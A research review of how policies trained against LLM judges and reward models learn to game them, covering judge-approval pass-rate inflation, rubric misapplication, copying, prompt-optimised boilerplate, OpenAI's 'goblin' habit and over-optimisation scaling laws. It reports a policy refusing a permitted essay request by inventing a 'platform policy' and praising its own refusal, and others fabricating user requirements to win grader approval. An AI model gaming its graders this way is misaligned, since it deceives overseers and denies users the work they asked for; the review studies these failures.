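Training raised the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 new questions from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

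Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. This was deliberate, since a policy that is usually right leaves few wrong answers for a judge to accept. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false accept rate and $m$ its false reject rate, then

$$\text{pass rate}-\text{accuracy}=(1-a)f-am$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training widened the gap to 0.735 by raising $f$ to about 0.9, so more than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training.

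The gap can never exceed $1-a$, because no pass rate exceeds 1. Zhou presents this bound as falsifiable, but it is true by arithmetic. The bound does help explain the results for stronger policies. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, it began at 84 percent accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The gap was small because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers in that run.

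### Do the errors fool other judges?

Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in the training. The figures below are percentages from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 96.4 → 96.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
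| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 75.0 → 65.0 |

The errors clearly transfer to Gemma and to the larger Qwen model. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its false accepts rose by only nine points, and it began to reject more correct answers, so it seems to have become worse at judging these texts in general. When the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

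It isn't clear what made the new errors convincing. Zhou found that the accepted wrong answers were shorter after training and had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic, and concludes that the policy did not exploit surface features. The shorter length rules out padding, but a clean structure is also a surface feature, and nobody tested whether the judges would have accepted the same faulty arithmetic in a messier layout.

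The judge, Qwen3-4B, could have caught most of these errors, since it solved 93 percent of the problems when working alone. Yet when Zhou instructed it to solve each problem before scoring, it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. That fell to 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Zhou's explanation is that seeing a candidate answer biases the judge towards it. The token limit may also matter. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so it probably scored most answers with almost no calculation. In a later experiment, the judge that solved problems for itself had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode on.

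Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, with no change in accuracy. In the other two, which differed only in their random seed, the pass rate didn't rise.

A judge without a reference answer does not always fail, at least in a short run. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had no answer key either, but it never overrated a small policy's responses on average. Its developers had calibrated it by adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 70 percent of answers scored 0.7 are correct. The policy's responses grew longer during training, but the reward did not rise with their length.

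### Selection without training

Best-of-n selection can produce the same gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself, then checked them with hidden unit tests. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true one for a random program and 59 points above it for the program the judge rated highest of the 16. The selected programs passed the tests 29 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random ones, so selection raised the judge's pass rate much more than the true one.

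The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect, even when the candidate programs were the same. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate for the programs it selected was 11 points below their true pass rate with a strict instruction and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

### Judges that reason before they score

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, so Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used scores from a stronger judge instead. This "gold judge" was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general user requests from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges built from Qwen3 models. Some learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores.

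These judges then supplied the reward for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell steeply. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast, so by that measure alone, reasoning had solved the problem.

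The researchers then read the outputs. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, added a note praising its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The gold judge's reasoning treated the invented policy as real and the refusal as correct, and the judge gave the response a 9. The Llama policy used this strategy in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The judge's prompt already included safeguards against such tricks, and several further attempts to fix the prompt failed.

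The table shows how well each kind of judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, and what happened when it was used to train a policy. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also works for graded scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
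| 14B, direct score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell late in training |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict how the gold judge would rate the resulting policy here. The judge with the highest agreement led to a policy that the gold judge stopped rating highly, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement led to one that the gold judge kept rating highly.

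Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is what makes a training judge effective. But their results could also mean that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, picks up its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the training judge also fools the gold judge. The other judges probably had different blind spots, which would explain why tricks that worked on them did not fool the gold judge. If so, the gold check failed because it was not independent of the reward.

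The tricks did work on one judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won 89.6 percent of its creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, but only 39.1 percent on a set of hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time, won 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This policy invented requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies built on Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so the tricks don't always transfer. Both judges that the policies fooled date from 2025, and the study can't show whether the same outputs would fool the strongest judges of late 2026.

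### When the judge misapplies a rubric

A rubric should make the judge's job easier by replacing one vague question about quality with many specific ones, but grading can still fail in two ways. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

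The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, or the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B. As the gold check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference between the panel's reward and the training judge's must come from the judges.

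Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of them all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

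| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10 percent of the medical criteria, so an ordinary audit would have given little warning of these exploitation rates. The exploitation rate is the share of errors among only the credits that raise the reward, rather than among all criteria as in an audit.

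The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off, so false credits must have been accumulating. The exploitation rate therefore can't have risen only because the policy ran out of real improvements, which would make a steady flow of false credits a larger share of the total. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same degree.

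The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify all 53,447 false credits. In 36 percent, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, the response was merely on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, and the mix barely changed during training. The model being trained produced more and more of the kind of text that judges already tended to over-credit, and apparently did not discover a new way to fool them. This failure is much harder to notice than a lone "{" or an invented policy.

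The stronger judge in this study, GPT-OSS-120B, is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled completely. The rubrics may have protected it here, because a refusal, however well justified, doesn't name the likely diagnosis and so fails most specific criteria. Liu and colleagues' policies had also learned their strategy from a judge trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and only after at least 700 steps.

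Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They placed the rubric in the policy's own instructions, sampled ten responses to each question, and measured how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\left[\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{question, rubric})\right]$$

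The logarithms are averages per token. When $\Delta$ is close to zero, the policy writes much the same responses without the rubric as it would with it, which is what training should achieve. In all four runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward gave no sign that training should stop. Each combination of judge and subject had only one run, so it is too early to rely on this measure.

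*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. Both studies warn that their stronger judges are not ground truth.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The second failure appeared even with the stronger training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained medical policy's responses with the original model's. When the panel was given the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent.

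Scores on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the two verdicts differ. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The likely reason is how the rubrics distribute points. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

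A judge could apply such a rubric perfectly and still train a policy to produce long, unfocused answers. A benchmark built on rubrics won't reliably reveal the problem, since this same policy kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

The preference for the original model also came from LLM judges without an answer key, so a bias toward short responses could explain part of it. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain that way. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the longer responses is only a correlation, and they suggest changing the weights to test it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a controlled environment where they plant a known bias in a rubric judge and can see when a policy starts to exploit it. With an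 ordinary judge, several biases act at once and are hard to tell apart.

### Copying that counts as faithful

A retrieval-augmented generator is a language model that answers a question using relevant documents it has been given. Developers often score such systems for faithfulness, which is whether the documents support the answer's claims and can be judged without a reference answer.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained generators from three model families with GRPO and a related method. The rewards were measures of word overlap that take little compute and approximate the criteria such judges score. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a policy optimises a stand-in for the judge rather than the judge itself.

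The policies learned to copy passages from the documents word for word. Accuracy was measured on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers. Counting only answers that a policy stated itself, the original models were right 51 percent of the time and the trained ones 21 percent. Across twelve retrained policies, the ones that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). When a policy gave its answer first and copied afterwards, the copying added clutter but left the answer intact.

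According to Nagori, a reference-free judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful. That rating would be correct, since text copied from a document is completely faithful to it. As with the incomplete rubrics, the fault is in what the developer chose to measure, because a generator can be perfectly faithful without answering the question.

RAGAS, a widely used tool for scoring such systems, returned no faithfulness score for 28 to 41 percent of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 percent of the original models' answers. The average score alone doesn't show that it covers fewer answers than before. Penalizing bad formatting, a common countermeasure, also backfired. In a controlled comparison with six seeds, the copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone but 0.99 in runs with the formatting penalty.

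### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

A system can learn to score higher with a judge without any change to a model's weights. Some developers have one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions, and they keep the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production, mostly to improve agents that review contracts.

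One judge in these loops checked whether an agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge had that explanation to compare with, but the same reason can be given in many different words, and the judge gave a lot of weight to certain key terms. The optimising model rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation was surrounded by boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

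This is a field report, and the test sets scored on explanations had fewer than 20 cases each. No single number of cases below 20 can produce both 23.1 and 80.0 percent, so the two rates probably don't cover the same cases. The size of the jump is uncertain, but the boilerplate is clear evidence of what the loop had found.

Wahi also describes how judges in the same project scored code. One program reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so the program would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming.

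*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes another experiment, in which language models proposed hypotheses that a table of experimental results could confirm or refute. An optimiser developed a prompting strategy that raised an LLM judge's scores. On a private table, the average score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell from 40 to 3 percent. About 3 percent of all possible claims about that table were true, so the hypotheses were no more accurate than claims picked at random.

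The strategy was for the model to name a mechanism for each hypothesis and explain why the opposite was also plausible. Hiding these explanations from the judge removed only part of the optimised hypotheses' advantage. The judge still preferred them in four of six comparisons, and rated them higher on novelty but not on quality. Surprising claims may be false more often, in which case rewarding novelty would steer the model away from the truth.

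One advantage of prompts over weights is that people can read them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests how far this helps by having GPT-5 check whether an optimised prompt states a strategy for gaming the reward. In Wahi's case, anyone who read the new prompt could see the boilerplate.

### A habit that spread at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a deployed product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

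The source was a personality setting called "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful and wise. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Per response, these mentions were about 78 times as common with the setting as without it.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, or whether the reward came from a prompted judge, a reward model or something else. So the case shows how a reward for style can favor particular words, but it isn't direct evidence about LLM judges.

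The training program applied this reward only to Nerdy responses, yet the words became more common in other responses at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI explains that what a model learns under one instruction often carries over to others. The company had also reused its models' outputs as examples for later training, which taught models to imitate the habit that the reward had started. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

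OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

A playful style has no correct answer to check against, so no test score fell as mentions of goblins became more common, and any single mention could seem charming. People noticed the increase because the word is so odd. If the reward had favoured a more ordinary habit, such as a reassuring tone or a confident opening, the habit might have spread just as far without anyone looking for the cause.

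## How does this differ from over-optimising a reward model?

Policies also exploit reward models, the scorers trained on people's preferences that LLM judges have partly replaced. Researchers call it over-optimisation when raising the proxy reward past a certain point lowers the true reward. Over-optimisation follows fairly regular curves, which developers can use to decide how long to train against an LLM judge that makes some kinds of error. But a policy that collapses onto a stock opener such as "Thought process:" doesn't follow these curves.

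### The true reward rises and then falls

The foundational measurements of over-optimisation come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on 90,000 of its verdicts. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

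Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gold score $R$ then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of over-optimisation. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

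$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Solving the formula for $n$ gives about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
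| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The true reward declines slowly. Picking the best of 10,000 samples instead of 147 loses about a fifth of the gain, and the true reward returns to its starting level only at about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula describes something real. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

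### What the 2026 re-examination changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. In their theory, a policy chooses among many candidate responses, and everything it can learn about their quality comes from $M$ pairwise comparisons. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, its average gain can't exceed

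$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For small $K$, the bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the initial rise in the older curves. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the comparisons have no more to offer, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors.

The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 extra nats. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by about 37 percent.

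In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$ and 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. The two logarithmic forms therefore fit the smallest proxy almost equally well, but results for the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ more clearly.

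The new law doesn't replace the old one, because its bound levels off, which explains why gains stop but not why the true reward then falls. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, without training a policy. They always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so more data also meant more varied prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may come from that variety.

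### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone, because outputs can score highly through lucky errors as well as quality. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. The true reward still rises with the score, so Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise couldn't explain the fall in their curves. Random judging errors likewise usually weaken the training signal without reversing it. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, quality tends to fall as scores rise among the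 top-scoring outputs.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model favours length even in answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline in their curves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply.

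Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model this way, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

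Dependence on form is mostly a mixture of the causal and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. An opener such as "Thought process:" often comes before a careful solution, which may be why some judges score it highly, but writing the opener doesn't solve the problem. A response containing only the opener is also far outside the ordinary responses on which the judge does well.

Whether any of the known cases are adversarial depends on how "adversarial" is defined. The invented usage policy in the reasoning-judge study and the keyword boilerplate in Wahi's project both look like manipulation, but selection for high scores could have produced either one without any competing goal.

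### Where the errors come from

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models made mistakes because their training data and size were limited. The gold model defined the right answer, so adding labels and enlarging the proxy brought its scores closer to the gold model's. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

A prompted judge has no training set of this kind. Its errors come from habits it acquired in general training, such as solving the question itself and giving the response little attention. The $M$ in Aouad and colleagues' formula has no counterpart here, and collecting more comparisons won't help unless someone fine-tunes the judge on them.

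A judge's prompt can still overfit when it is tuned on limited data. Wahi describes a team that tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories, where its verdicts exactly matched human labels 80 percent of the time. With the same instructions, the exact match rate was 51.9 percent on the full set of 54 repositories.

The distinction between LLM judges and reward models is also blurry because a modern reward model is a language model with extra training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models with identical data and settings, and found that differences in values between the base models carried over into the reward models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests the opposite for sensitivity to added prefixes. The base models started with different patterns of preferences, but the reward models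 built on them became similar after training, so most of that bias probably came from the training.

The two results are compatible if some biases survive preference training better than others. Either way, a developer can't assume that a reward model's errors come only from too little data.

### Slow decline and sudden lock-in

A policy that finds a string the judge accepts can change much faster than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the patterns that took over had earned only 234 to 804 rewards before the takeover registered, in runs of 76,800 responses. Each reward makes a pattern more likely to appear and earn further rewards, so the winning pattern crowds out the others. When Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed, the KL divergence surged as the responses shrank to a few words, which did not happen in a comparable healthy run.

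Early measurements may not predict a collapse. In Huang and colleagues' collapsed runs, a curve fitted to the early steps would have predicted continued improvement.

Not all judges fail this way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* repeats Gao and colleagues' design with judges that write their verdicts. The task was creative writing, and the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of stories labelled by which had received more votes on Reddit. Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's labels and were then used to train policies. The gold judge compared the policies' stories to give each policy an Elo rating. In one run, with a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. This looks much more like over-optimisation of a reward model than like a collapse.

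Whether training fails suddenly or gradually probably depends on the kind of error the judge makes, not on the type of judge. If one string earns a high score on every prompt, the policy only has to learn to produce that string. If the judge overscores vague or half-finished answers, the policy has to exploit that differently on each prompt, and real improvements can continue alongside the false ones. If this is right, training against a reward model that gave a high score to one fixed string would also fail suddenly.

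A policy can also develop a habit of form without any visible decline in its ratings. In the same creative writing study, one policy received one of the highest ratings from the gold judge when 94 percent of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect this repetition.

### Does a larger judge help?

Among Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, the larger ones had a smaller $\beta$. The highest true reward that best-of-n selection can reach is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ unchanged would double that maximum.

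Larger judges also performed better in the creative writing study. The table shows the average rating of the five best checkpoints of a policy with four billion parameters.

| Judge size | Judge gives only a verdict | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14 billion | 1630 | 1437 |

Among judges that gave only a verdict, the larger one trained the better policy, though even that judge was already much larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned first. All of these judges learned from the same gold labels, and the gold judge also rated the policies, so the trained judges resemble Gao and colleagues' proxies more than they resemble a prompted judge. The ratings may also reflect the gold judge's preferences. When a different and larger judge compared outputs from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose the output from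 the verdict-only kind in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even.

The size of a prompted judge or trained verifier predicts little about which empty answers it accepts, as Zhao and colleagues' results already suggested. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, xVerify, with half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4 percent of problems, while Qwen3.6, with 35 billion, did far worse.

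Policy size seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence. But in the creative writing study, larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. A larger policy may move further in each step, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the older result.

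### Does a KL limit protect?

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep the policy among outputs that the reward model scores correctly. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

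Weak limits did better in the creative writing study. With the strongest of five settings, the policy's rating peaked at 357 in the portion of the run with KL data, and with the weakest at 1122. The researchers didn't test a weaker setting, so they don't know where a looser limit would start to do harm.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a KL penalty can fail completely. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can earn an unlimited average reward by occasionally producing outputs that the model vastly overrates. Its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero, and its outputs are no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a weak enough penalty lets the true reward grow without limit.

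The two reward models examined appeared to be light-tailed. A direct search for token sequences that one of them scored highly also found nothing that training would be likely to exploit. The best sequence was so improbable that using it in just 1 percent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. A KL penalty would easily prevent a policy from learning to use it.

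Judges that accept stock phrases are a different case because their rewards are bounded. A true/false judge never gives more than 1, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as one way to rule out the catastrophe they describe. But a policy can collapse without enormous rewards if it finds a string that earns more than its honest answers do, and such strings can be easy to produce.

An illustrative calculation shows how cheap. Suppose a policy first produces a string with probability $p$, and after training it always produces that string. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is

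$$1\cdot\log\frac{1}{p}=-\log p$$

At $p=1\%$ this is 4.6 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 271 samples, and close to the 4 nats at the peak of the worked example. A strict cap of 4 nats would still let the policy give the string in about 93 percent of its responses.

The same formula applies to any feature of form, however long the response. If a third of a policy's responses already contain a bulleted list, changing the policy to use one every time produces a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the original, as long as the relative probabilities of the responses with lists stay the same.

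One percent is a high starting rate for an empty answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the untouched policy wrote one of the patterns 19 times in 174,760. Always writing one would take a KL divergence of about 9.1 nats from that policy, which is still less than the 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment.

The calculation also suggests when a KL limit might help. A policy that solves a problem 20 percent of the time needs 1.6 nats of divergence to solve it every time, while always producing a string that starts at 1 percent takes 4.6 nats, so the limit favours the correct answer. If the policy solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, always solving it takes 6.9 nats, and the limit favours the string. A KL limit would therefore protect least on hard problems, where policies in that study exploited their judges.

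This treats each problem separately, but a real policy changes on all of them at once. It also shows only which outcomes a limit allows, not which ones training will produce. There is little direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed despite a small KL penalty, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used no penalty, so its results can't show whether a stricter one would have prevented the takeovers. Gao and colleagues had already made the general point in 2022 that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

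### Reward models respond to form too

Reward models make statistical errors, but they also have biases of form, as LLM judges do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took responses that contained a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often four models preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. An unbiased model would score 50 percent.

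| Model | Bold text | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (generative reward model) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

All four strongly preferred bold text, but they differed on emojis. ArmoRM was neutral about lists, possibly because it scores several aspects of quality separately, but separate scoring didn't prevent it from preferring bold text.

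Very little data can create such a bias. The researchers removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51.0 percent of the time, which is close to neutral. When they added biased pairs amounting to 0.14 percent of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5 percent. At 0.7 percent it reached 77.5 percent, and the preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88.0 percent.

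Policies trained on these reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's newest responses than when the policy learned from one fixed batch. Even the reward model without added bias made the policy's formatting heavier, perhaps because that reward model still gave bold text slightly higher scores.

People share some of these preferences. On a public comparison site, the responses people voted for contained bold text and lists more often than the ones they rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger and included emojis and links, which people didn't favour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM evaluators and found that they preferred the more structured of two responses 89.5 percent of the time. Across all the biases it examined, the models disagreed with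 the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. It looked for the cause in reward models' training data and concluded that standard training magnifies small patterns in that data.

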